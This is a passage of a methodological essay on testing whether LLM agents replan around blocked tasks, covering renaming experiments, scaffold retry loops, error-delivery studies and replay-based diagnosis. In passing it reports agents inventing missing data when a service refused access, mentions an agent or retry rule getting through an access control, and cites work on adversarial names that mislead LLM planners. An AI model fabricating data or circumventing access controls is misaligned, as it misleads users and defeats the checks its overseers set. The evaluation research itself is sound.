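Unfamiliar names can make a task harder even when nothing else changes. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested this on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, by renaming the terms that describe the blocks' positions. The possible moves and the shortest solutions stayed the same, but the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow, but it never refused to answer.

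The choice of names matters too. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes training one language model to choose names that mislead another but don't affect a conventional planning program. A tester should therefore draw names at random and use several sets for each task.

### Checking for contamination and resemblance

A model may recognise a known task in disguise. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new tasks in each of eight standard planning domains, then made a second version of each task in which random strings replaced all the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it still consistently recognised four of the eight domains. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the grid.

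Recognising a domain doesn't seem to have helped the model cope with renaming. The number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. But a tester can't assume that recognition never helps, since a model that recognises a task may also remember how to solve it.

Reading the agent's reasoning for names of known tasks is therefore a useful check, but some models don't show their reasoning, and a model may use a resemblance to a known task without mentioning it. A second check is to give the model the error message and the list of tools, withhold the rule, and ask it to choose a remedy. With two possible remedies and no clues, the model should be right about half the time. If it is right in 21 or more of 30 trials, which would happen by chance only 2% of the time, something about the task reveals the remedy.

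The tester should also generate new tasks for each study and keep them private until it ends. The model then can't have memorised their answers, though it may still have practised on tasks of the same kind.

### Checking that each task can be solved

Every task needs a solution, and the agent has to be able to find it with the information available, so these two requirements need separate checks. A search program with full access to the rules can show that a solution exists. Debnath and colleagues used one that tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on up to a limit. It solved 126 of 200 Blocksworld tasks. They excluded the rest because reaching the limit doesn't show whether a task has a solution.

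To check that the agent could discover the rule, the tester needs to have people or programs try the task with only what the agent receives. At least one person solved every *AgentEscapeBench* puzzle through the same interface the models used. If a task has only two possible remedies, one person could succeed by luck, so several people should try it.

Simple programs can also show that a task is possible with the number of actions allowed. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), programs that first explored and then used the best option they had found consistently outperformed language models, so the models' lower scores can't be due to impossible tasks or too few actions.

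### Crossing the surface with the remedy

A task can look familiar or unfamiliar, and its remedy can be usual or unusual. Testing all four combinations separates memorised responses from replanning better than testing unfamiliar tasks alone.

In the sales example, suppose the agent has one tool that renews its login and another that opens a new batch of reports with its own login. In half of the runs, renewing an expired login works. In the rest, the server renews only logins that are still valid, so the agent has to open a new batch. A manual states which rule applies. For the unfamiliar version, the tester replaces the key terms in the error message, tools and manual with random names.

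| | Usual remedy | Unusual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar surface | "Login expired"; renewing it works | "Login expired"; only a new batch works |
| Unfamiliar surface | "Q7RD is K2VX"; the renamed renewal tool works | "Q7RD is K2VX"; only the renamed batch tool works |

An agent repeating a memorised script should fail when an obstacle looks familiar but needs an unusual remedy, because the familiar wording triggers the wrong response. If the agent is replanning, it should succeed wherever it can discover the rule. The table below gives illustrative shares of runs in which the agent's first remedy after reading the manual is correct.

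| Agent | Familiar, usual | Familiar, unusual | Unfamiliar, usual | Unfamiliar, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a memorised script | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Replans | 95% | 90% | 80% | 75% |

The tester can summarise the pattern in one number. If *F* is the success rate with the familiar surface and *N* the rate with the unfamiliar one, the interaction is

(*F*_usual − *F*_unusual) − (*N*_usual − *N*_unusual).

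The difference between the two brackets is 90 points for the script and zero for the replanning agent. If opening a batch is harder than renewing a login, the extra difficulty appears in both brackets and cancels out. The difficulty of reading strange names also cancels out, provided it is about the same for both remedies. The cancellation can fail if some of the rates are close to 0% or 100%, because those rates can't fall or rise much further.

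Estimating the interaction takes many runs because it combines four uncertain success rates. With 100 runs in each combination and success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

An agent that renews the login against the manual's advice isn't necessarily following a script. Manuals go out of date, and the agent may have good reason to trust its general knowledge more. Its next move is more informative, because the failed renewal confirms the manual's advice. An agent that uses this evidence should open a new batch.

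### When failure may only show that the task is harder

An agent may fail an unfamiliar task because the task is harder, not because the agent relies on stock moves. The tester can reduce this problem by matching the structure of the familiar and unfamiliar versions as closely as possible, with the same number of tools, the same dependencies between steps and the same shortest route.

Debnath and colleagues measure structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan. For tasks too large to search fully, they recommend an established estimate, *h*_add, which ignores that one action can undo the results of another. It ranked tasks in nearly the same order as the true shortest-plan length did, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 across three domains.

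But their renaming experiment also shows that tasks with identical structures can differ in difficulty for a language model. The tester should therefore report the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions instead of relying on the raw score. *SynthWorlds* (2025), which pairs questions about real entities with equivalent questions about invented ones, calls this the knowledge advantage:

KA = *P*_R − *P*_S,

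where *P*_R is performance with real entities and *P*_S is performance with synthetic ones.

Corrêa and colleagues' results show why the gap matters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved similar numbers of the 360 tasks with random names, 152 and 142 respectively. With ordinary names, they had solved 205 and 161, so renaming reduced GPT-5's total by 53 and Gemini's by only 19.

A gap between the familiar and unfamiliar versions could come from the block or from the rest of the task, and unblocked runs of both versions can separate the two. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of familiar runs and 70% of unfamiliar runs when nothing is blocked. If the block lowers these rates to 70% and 50%, both fall by 20 points, so unfamiliarity has not made recovery harder. If the unfamiliar rate instead falls to 20%, a drop of 50 points, the agent copes much worse with an unfamiliar block. The earlier control,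 in which the tester tells the agent the remedy, can then show whether the agent could carry it out.

*SynthWorlds* also measures how much the gap shrinks when the model can look up outside information. A similar measure for a blocked task is the gap before the agent has the manual minus the gap afterwards. An agent that replans should do much better on unfamiliar tasks once it has the manual, whereas an agent that ignores the manual should not.

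### How familiar cues influence agents

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world study described earlier, is a good example of matched difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B made ten runs on each of 300 grids, and the researchers compared each move with the best route found by a search algorithm. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The rotated and reflected grids had the same size, number of walls and shortest route length as the originals.

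The agent's steady performance on rotated mazes is weak evidence about novel obstacles, because a rotated maze is as familiar as the original. The agent could also see every wall from the start, so it never met an unexpected block.

The study's useless key is more relevant, because it is a familiar cue that the agent has no reason to respond to. In the grid with a key but no door, 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected if it chose a route at random. The paper suggests that the model associates keys with progress in games.

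Familiar words can also help a model. Park and colleagues tested two models on small cooking tasks with either meaningful or random names. GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time with random names and 45% with meaningful ones, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with both. The experiment used only four hand-made maps, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a tester can't assume removing familiar words affects every model equally.

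### Exploring and getting stuck when the rules are hidden

The grid-world researchers left out partly hidden grids because GPT-OSS-20B and even GPT-5.1-Thinking kept returning to known dead ends, and they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability to avoid this. Park and colleagues had agents explore a partly hidden grid, find a set of locations and activate them in an order determined by hidden dependencies. The newer models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached success rates of 100%.

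Park and colleagues also devised a way to identify wasted moves without assuming one correct route. At each step, the useful destinations are unvisited cells and known locations that are ready to activate. If the goal itself is ready, it is the only useful destination. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any of them. But an agent could still wander between several destinations, getting closer to one and then another, so the method also keeps a score for the period since the agent last made progress:

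*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*.

Here *c* is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, *e* counts uses of a connection between cells beyond the second, and *n* counts visits to a cell beyond the second. When there are several useful destinations, a move that increases *S* is an error. An agent can therefore check a dead end and come back once without penalty, but going into the dead end again counts as an error.

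An error counts as an exploration error if no known location is ready to activate, as an exploitation error if the agent should be using what it has already found, and as both if either approach would have been reasonable. Across 13 models, a straight line relating success to the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 94.7% of the variation in success. For exploitation errors, the figure was 0.6%. The first result is partly a consequence of the task, since an agent that doesn't explore can't find the goal.

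Some failures came from poor record-keeping. Adding an automatic summary of what the agent had already seen raised GPT-4.1's success from 63.0% to 92.6%, although the summary contained no new information. A tester can give the agent such a summary in both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so that memory problems are less likely to look like rigidity.

An agent can also succeed at an unfamiliar task through chance variation in its moves. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which the position of one part can lock another. The agent had to free a target part within 20 moves. When a part is stuck, the agent can find out what is blocking it only by moving the others.

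In the first experiment, OpenAI's o1 chose the moves for a robot arm. It made ten attempts with each of three kinds of information: colour images, colour images with depth, and an exact description of every part's position. It solved the puzzle in 80% of attempts with each, but took up to 11 moves to reach that rate with colour images and up to 15 with the exact description. A simple program that worked out the locks by trial and error solved the puzzle every time.

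Zenkri and Brock suspected that mistakes in reading the images were helping. To test this, they ran GPT-4o in a simulation and sometimes told it the opposite of what a move had done. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of 30 attempts. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in roughly two-thirds of attempts. The share of attempts with action loops, which they defined as sequences of at least three moves that occur more than once, fell by about a quarter from around 80%.

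They caution that the improvement doesn't show better reasoning. The false reports may have just disrupted the agent's repetition, and a tester who looked only at success would have credited the agent with better problem solving. Both models are old. The simulation also used a different model from the robot experiment, so it can't directly explain the robot's results.

The evidence that fewer loops caused the improvement is also limited. Failed attempts last for all 20 moves, so they have more chances to include a repeated sequence. Even a program that moved one of four parts at random would repeat some three-move sequence in most 20-move attempts. A tester should include such a program as a baseline for both success and loops.

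### Long chains of unfamiliar tools

*AgentEscapeBench* tests longer tasks, in which the agent has to pass the result of one tool to the next. The puzzles have 5 to 25 connected tools and items. The figures for each model and for humans come from one attempt per puzzle. The last column shows the expected success rate on the largest puzzles if the chance of a fatal mistake at each tool or item stayed the same as on the smallest.

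| | Success with 5 | Success with 25 | Expected with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 43.3% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 13.3% | 65% |

Guo and colleagues take the gap between people and models as a sign that models struggle to transfer their abilities to unfamiliar settings. The results don't establish this, because the benchmark has no familiar puzzles of the same length for comparison. Opus's decline is almost exactly what a constant rate of mistakes would produce. Chance could also explain the difference between people and Opus on the largest puzzles, since there were only 30 of them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini declined much more than a constant rate would produce, which suggests that length caused them additional trouble.

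The agents' calls partly show what went wrong. On puzzles with 20 tools and items, when Opus called a tool that depended on earlier results, it used values from the right source only 48.0% of the time. Gemini did so 52.6% of the time, and the weaker models less than 20% of the time. Guo and colleagues say the weaker models fell back on guesses. Guessing can work to some extent, because after a failed call the environment tells the agent which values were correct.

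The puzzles are also more familiar than their stories suggest. The combinations of tools are new, but the tools perform standard operations, such as opening a compressed file or finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In a published example, inspecting a tool reveals which other tool supplies each of its inputs, so an agent can solve much of the puzzle by following these connections.

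No tool stops working partway through, so the benchmark doesn't directly test replanning. A tester could adapt it by disabling one tool during the run and providing another chain that produces the same value. A second version with the same connections but an everyday setting, such as preparing an invoice, would show how much of any failure was due to unfamiliarity.

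## Separating the model's choices from those of its scaffold

Even an unfamiliar obstacle can't show that a model replans if the scaffold decides what happens after a failure. The scaffold may repeat the failed call, ask the model for a new plan, or end the run early. A tester who attributes these actions to the model may mistake the scaffold's code for replanning, or conclude that the model is rigid when a step limit ended the run.

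### How scaffolds produce and hide replanning

Some retries never reach the model. LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a component that can retry a failed tool call. If a retry inside the tool layer succeeds, the model receives an ordinary result and has no record of the failure. Google's retry plugin, mentioned earlier, involves the model but also gives it guidance on reflecting before the next attempt.

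Other scaffolds prompt the model for a new plan. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested a web agent that divides each task into subgoals. A language model checks whether the agent has achieved each subgoal, and after repeated failures the scaffold sends a replanning prompt: "You need to propose a NEW high-level plan." The prompt also has the model consider whether to start over or continue from its last successful action. A new plan after this prompt is weak evidence that the model would have changed course on its own, because the model was instructed to write one.

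One round of replanning substantially improved GPT-5 nano's success on these tasks. But Aghzal and colleagues compared runs with and without the extra round, so some of the gain may have come from having another attempt.

A scaffold can also keep an agent running. In an NVIDIA virtual assistant, if the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues found this loop with a program that searches agents' source code for cycles without an effective limit. The program flagged 74 cases in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Seventeen were retry loops.

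One of the retry loops, in a project called LiteRAG, prompts a model for a plan until the code can parse and accept one. If parsing fails, the loop discards the error and prompts the model again. A trajectory from this agent could contain several different plans, even though the code triggered each request and the model may have varied the plans only by chance.

The survey doesn't show how often scaffolds cause apparent replanning, because Hou and colleagues examined code rather than runs. They also excluded retry loops with a working limit, which can also look like replanning, and they don't know how many unlimited loops their program missed across the whole collection.

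Scaffolds can hide persistence or replanning as well:

- Step limits end a run whatever the model would have done next. LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK both let developers set one.
- Loop detectors can block a repeated call or end the run. Instructions can have a similar effect: one of the web agent's prompts forbids repeating the previous action, so some of the variety in its moves may come from the prompt.
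- Scaffolds may delete failed attempts from the history. Anthropic's context-editing feature clears old tool results to save space, which can remove evidence that the model needs to choose a new route.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) describes a retry cap that hid what an agent would have done. The benchmark's agents create issues (records of problems to fix) and write reports in GitLab, a platform for software projects. One fault rejected the first three attempts to write anything, but the scaffold allowed only three identical attempts. In a small pilot with DeepSeek V4 Pro, all four failed runs with this fault ended when the cap blocked a fourth attempt, which would have got past the fault.

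Raising the cap can show whether it caused a stop. In a later experiment on different tasks, Gupta allowed four attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still failed all 24 faulted runs, but this time they stopped after two or three rejections, with model calls remaining. The cap didn't cause these stops, although other parts of the scaffold, such as its messages, may have influenced them.

### An attribution procedure

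Five steps can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's:

1. Log who issued each retry. The tester should record the calls the model proposes, the calls the scaffold runs and the requests each tool receives. If the export tool receives four requests but the model proposed only two, other software issued the rest.
2. Run the same model in a bare loop. This scaffold passes on the task, the tool descriptions and the unaltered results. It keeps the full history, issues no retries and adds no messages.
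3. Cross models with scaffolds by running every model in every scaffold on the same blocked tasks.
4. Replace the replanning prompt with a neutral message of equal length, sent at the same moment. "Continue with the task using the conversation so far", padded to the right length, would do.
5. Compare next actions from an identical saved context. The tester stops a run just after the failure, saves the conversation, makes copies that differ only in how the scaffold presents the failure, and records the model's next move in each.

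The neutral message controls for the extra turn, but if the scaffold sends it only when the agent tries to finish too early, its arrival may still hint to the model that something is wrong. The tester therefore also needs runs with no message.

Comparing saved contexts gives the clearest evidence about a single move, because the earlier parts of the run are identical. If the model's output varies, the tester should sample many times from each copy of the context. The comparison doesn't show whether a different first move leads to a better result, so the tester still needs complete runs.

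### The same error can lead to different moves

*Same Error, Different Recovery* used the saved-context method with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Its experiments varied four features of how a scaffold delivers an error:

- **Placement:** the error stays in the tool's result, or a note in a user message restates it.
- **Guidance:** the scaffold adds nothing, or adds a sentence stating what to do.
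- **Retained history:** the failed call and its result stay in the conversation, or the scaffold removes them.
- **Turn structure:** the note joins an existing message, or opens a new user turn after the failure.

The first study used 60 invented scenarios, such as looking up a flight, each with three kinds of error. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the argument after a mistake in the call, and stop and tell the user after an error the agent could not fix. The software always produced the same output from the same input, so any difference in the next move came from how the error was delivered.

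The table shows how often five of the models repeated the call after a temporary error. In the two columns with a note, the scaffold also removed the failed call and its result.

| Model | Error in tool result | Error in tool result, with guidance | Note | Note, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
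| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Qwen3-8B never repeated the call when the error was in the tool result, but always repeated it when the error was in a note. A tester who used only one of these scaffolds would be misled about how persistent the model is.

The note alone did not necessarily make models better at judging errors. On errors the models could not fix, Qwen3-8B's rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to 30%. The note seems to have made both models more likely to call a tool regardless of the error. Adding guidance restored correct stopping to 100%, but the guidance stated the right action, so this result measures whether the models followed it, not whether they could diagnose the failure.

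Llama models responded differently. When the scaffold removed the failed call, Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after an error it could not fix, even if the scaffold also added "Do not call any tool again." When the scaffold kept the failed call and opened a new user turn after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

The second study tested this form on new scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original error, 2% with the failed call removed and 100% with the call kept and a new turn added. Keeping the call and adding a turn did 3.9 points better than removing the call across the smaller models and 5.3 points better across the larger ones. Without the two Llama models responsible for most of the gain, the difference was close to zero.

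The study also tested one Qwen model from each size group at 30 points from real coding sessions. For both models, keeping the call and adding a note with guidance in a new turn raised the share of correct next moves by 34 percentage points compared with leaving the error unchanged.

The earlier finding was that small models tend to copy a recorded failed call. In the larger models where the researchers could measure the record's effect, it usually made the failed call less likely, but made it more likely in about 12% of cases.

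### Where better delivery helped

The third study built the new-turn form into software that runs language models. The software had to detect and classify errors itself. On ToolMaze, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion.

| Success on ToolMaze | Smaller models, off | Smaller models, on | Larger models, off | Larger models, on |
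|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61.0% | 60.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Transient fault | 2.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Permanent fault | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The experiment used only ToolMaze's single-route tasks, so the gain is not evidence that the agent found a new route. An agent passed after a transient fault if it repeated the call and completed the required steps, and after a permanent fault if it stopped calling other tools. Whenever the software classified the error correctly, the added guidance told the agent to do these same things.

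The software gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of these errors and none for 66.3%. A comparison scaffold with access to the type of every planted fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, probably at least partly because its guidance was always correct.

The software produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of longer tasks with both visible and silent faults. Success on its explicit errors changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. One reason may be that Loud/Quiet scores the final state of the whole task, while the software changes only one decision. The software also gave no guidance about missing tools.

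Results with a coding agent were mixed. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new delivery. Without it, the agent did so in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B, and sometimes invented the missing data. When the service failed only temporarily, the new delivery helped Qwen3-32B and seemed to hurt Qwen3-8B. With six tasks per model, these differences are only suggestive.

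### Advice compared with a neutral message

Gupta tested whether recovery advice helps more than a neutral message. For the main experiment, Gupta planned 1,944 runs with three models and two agent frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. If an agent tried to finish with required steps missing, the scaffold could give it one more turn. The neutral message told the agent to "take one more ordinary turn", while the advice listed the unfinished steps and explained how to proceed.

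| Model | Effect of advice on success, in points | Range allowing for missing results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

The ranges account only for missing results, not for chance variation. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 are therefore inconclusive, and even the drop for GPT-4o mini is based on only nine related tasks.

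Advice seems to have made GPT-4o mini give up. In 20 pairs of matching runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice, and all 20 involved a rate limit. After receiving the advice, the failing agents made no further calls, though they still had six tools available. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete". That instruction may have caused them to stop, but other parts of the message could have too. A tester who saw only the failed runs might have blamed the model for failing to replan.

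An earlier experiment shows why the neutral message matters. In runs with rate limits, GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 21 of 48 under the basic scaffold and in 43 when the scaffold could offer another turn with advice. It succeeded in 46 with the neutral message, and also in 46 when the scaffold made one automatic retry. The opportunity to continue, rather than the advice, probably accounts for most of the gain.

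Newer models can also do worse with advice. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, advice lowered success by 7.9 points, and every loss occurred when the server rejected several writes in a row.

Later experiments used a revised policy in which the scaffold handled some recovery automatically and the advice included information about which operations had actually run. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 67 of 96 runs with automatic recovery alone, 72 with a neutral message added and 82 with the information and advice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could not improve because they already completed every recoverable case with a known result.

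A further study tested GPT-4o mini on six related tasks that Gupta had not used with the revised policy. The agent reached the correct state in at least 161 of 192 runs with the information and advice, compared with 142 with the neutral message. Some of that gain could come from information the agent had previously lacked. Removing the issue numbers from the advice made no clear difference (47 successes in 48 runs, compared with 46), but the advice still contained other information about what had happened.

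### A model-by-scaffold table

Suppose one company sells model A in a scaffold with a replanning prompt, and another sells model B in a bare loop. After a failed export, the first product tries a new route in 85% of runs and the second in 15%. Model A looks much better at replanning in this comparison.

The tester then runs both models and a third one in three scaffolds. As in the earlier test, one error message has two possible causes. The login has expired in half of the runs, and the folder is full in the other half. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent tries a new route. The last column covers only runs with the replanning prompt in which the agent tries a new route, and it shows how often that route suits the cause. Guessing between the two remedies would give 50%.

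| Model | Bare loop | Neutral message | Replanning prompt | New route suits the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 85% | 51% |
| B | 15% | 20% | 80% | 48% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |

Replacing model A with model B changes the rate by 5 points in each scaffold, while replacing the bare loop with the replanning prompt changes it by 65 points for both models. With 100 runs in each cell, the margin of error on either difference is about 11 points, so A and B are indistinguishable. The extra turn explains about 5 of the 65 points, and the content of the prompt explains the other 60.

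The apparent replanning of A and B therefore comes from the scaffold. The prompt makes them try something new, but what they try doesn't depend on the cause of the block. Model C usually tries a new route without being asked. The tester should check its choices in the bare loop to confirm that they also suit the cause without the prompt.

If model A's new routes had suited the cause in 90% of runs, the conclusion would be that it can replan but seldom does unless the scaffold prompts it to. That would resemble the set-shifting experiment, in which GPT-5.5 scored much higher when it was told to switch after a failure.

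Every cell also needs unblocked runs, because a model may work badly with a scaffold or its supporting software for reasons unrelated to the block. *Same Error, Different Recovery* reports that Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of fault-free ToolMaze runs with one program for running models and 24% with another. In the coding-agent experiment, Korean characters in the folder names broke the agent's file paths and lowered fault-free success by 67 percentage points, a drop that at first seemed to come from the new delivery.

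### Judging the system or the model

The objection to separating the model's choices from those of its scaffold is that a model can't call a tool by itself, so only the complete system acts. Even the bare loop is a scaffold because it has an error format and a stopping rule, and the results above show that such details can change a model's next move.

The objection is correct for questions about a particular product. A company that wants to know whether its agent will recover from a server fault, or get past an access control, should test the system it plans to run. The access control has been bypassed whether the model or a retry rule found the way through. A system can even adapt to a block without the model choosing the remedy, if the scaffold reads the log and selects one.

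Judging the model rather than the whole system requires results from several scaffolds. This matters when someone wants to know which of two models adapts better, whether training has made a model pursue outcomes, or whether the behaviour will continue after an operator changes the scaffold. A claim that a model cannot replan also requires tests in scaffolds that encourage replanning, since a poor result in a bare loop may only show that the model doesn't replan unprompted.

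Testers can't always separate the model's contribution to the behaviour from the scaffold's. Removing the failed call and adding a note with guidance helped most of the models recover from temporary errors, but it stopped Llama-3.3-70B from giving up when it should. When a scaffold's effect depends on the model like this, the tester should report the result for each combination of model and scaffold instead of an average.

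## Judging a run that has already happened

Most claims that an agent worked around an obstacle come from logs of ordinary runs, in which nobody planned the block. Suppose the company in the sales example finds such a log, in which the export tool returned "export failed (code 1)". The agent then opened the export log, found that its login had expired, renewed the login and filed the report.

### What a log can support

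This log shows that the agent looked for the cause before it chose a remedy, and that the remedy suited what it found. If the agent had renewed the login first and opened the log afterwards, the entry couldn't have influenced its choice.

But, like any single run, it can't show what the agent would have done if something else, such as a full folder, had been the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue more generally that someone who labels a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the agent's behaviour from something that merely occurred alongside it. They argue that claims about causes need an experiment that continues the run from a saved state with one thing changed.

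A large archive of logs gives a tester some evidence of whether an agent is replanning. The same error message will sometimes have had different causes, and the tester can compare what the agent did after it found each cause. But the causes were not assigned at random. Logins tend to expire in long runs, for example, so a difference in the agent's moves could come from the length of the run rather than the cause of the error.

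### Reading the log step by step

1. Mark the first blocked action. This is the first call that the block caused to fail, which may come long before anyone can see that something is wrong. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible need not be the one that most affected the outcome. If the database returned last month's figures and the agent noticed only after exporting them, the blocked action is the query.
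2. Code the moves that follow, using the codes and route classes described earlier.
3. List the alternatives that were open at that point. The list should include only tools and facts that the agent had or could have found.
4. Check what the scaffold contributed, such as automatic retries, a replanning prompt or a step limit.
5. Write down what each hypothesis predicts for the next move. Someone who hasn't seen the rest of the log should do this, because it is easy to find a reason for any move afterwards. The agent's other runs show what its stock moves are. If it usually exports plain text after a failure, renewing the login counts in favour of replanning. If it usually renews the login, both hypotheses predict the same move and this run can't separate them.

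### Branching from a saved state

If the tester can restore the environment, they can find out what the agent would have done if the block had had a different cause. In the sales example, the tester restores everything, including the conversation, to the moment before the agent opened the export log, and creates two branches. One is left unchanged. In the other, the login is valid, the folder is full, and the log entry records that. The same model then continues from each branch several times, in the same scaffold. If it renews the login in the original branch and uses the overflow folder in the changed one, its choice depends on the cause of the block.

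Rerunning the whole task would be harder to interpret because the new run can diverge for reasons unrelated to the decision being judged. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system for managing what an agent keeps in its context, therefore holds the run fixed up to that decision.

As with any planted cause, the changed fact has to be true in the environment as well as in the log entry. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a related mistake, in which a tester deletes an error from the agent's history but leaves the damage the error caused.

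Five continuations per branch are enough only if the agent's behaviour changes almost completely. If it renews the login in all five continuations of one branch and in none of the other, a difference that large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. A split of four to one could easily be chance, as in the earlier example with five runs per cause.

A restored state can also differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which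 calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

The final scores matched in all 24 states, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. The tester should therefore compare the unchanged branch with the original run step by step. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses matching to decide which reconstructed contexts qualify for analysis, but does not infer from a match that a proposed repair would work.

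### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Several methods use replay to find the step that made a run fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, has the same model choose again at one step and measures how the outcomes shift. The paper validates this method on synthetic cases with known answers.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn replay into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. Small models worked as agents in a simulated back office, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. After a failure, another model read the whole run, picked one step and proposed one replacement action. The software restored the exact state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue alone, five times. As a placebo, it also made five continuations with the agent's original action. The score is

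causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When the software replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A tester who changed one fact, reran the task once and saw it succeed could easily credit the change with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

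In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original refund.

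Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points (95% interval of 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little.

The results also give reasons for caution about reading logs without replay:

- Agreement about where a run went wrong is a poor guide to what would have fixed it. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models most often chose in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but ranked eighth on causal repair.
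- Readings vary. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 runs twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them.
- Hindsight can help the reader. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it knew that the run had failed, but 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run without knowing how it would end. Three other models showed no clear gap. A missed option that looks obvious in the log may have been less obvious to the agent.

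ReplayRCA changes the agent's action and leaves the obstacle in place, so it doesn't test for replanning. It shows which action would have rescued the run, but this may not identify the original mistake. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a correction at either step may work. A test of replanning can keep the restored state and the placebo, but it should change what the agent finds rather than the agent's action. The failures also came from a narrow range of agents, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62.

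### Freezing an agent in the middle of a loop

A tester who has the agent's complete prompt can sample its next move even if the environment no longer exists. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with stuck agents in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran models including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and used a script to find repeated actions. After checking by hand that the website wasn't at fault, they froze the context at the third and sixth repetition. They then had other models produce one next action from each frozen context.

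A judge model gave 2 points if the agent acknowledged the repetition and tried to fix it, 1 if it changed course without acknowledging the repetition, and 0 if it repeated the action again. The table shows five of the 13 models. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming the paper rescaled the points to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | Repeated the action again | Changed course without acknowledging it | Acknowledged it and changed course |
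|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner (incomplete run) | 21.3% | 20.0% | 58.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 16.6% | 48.9% |
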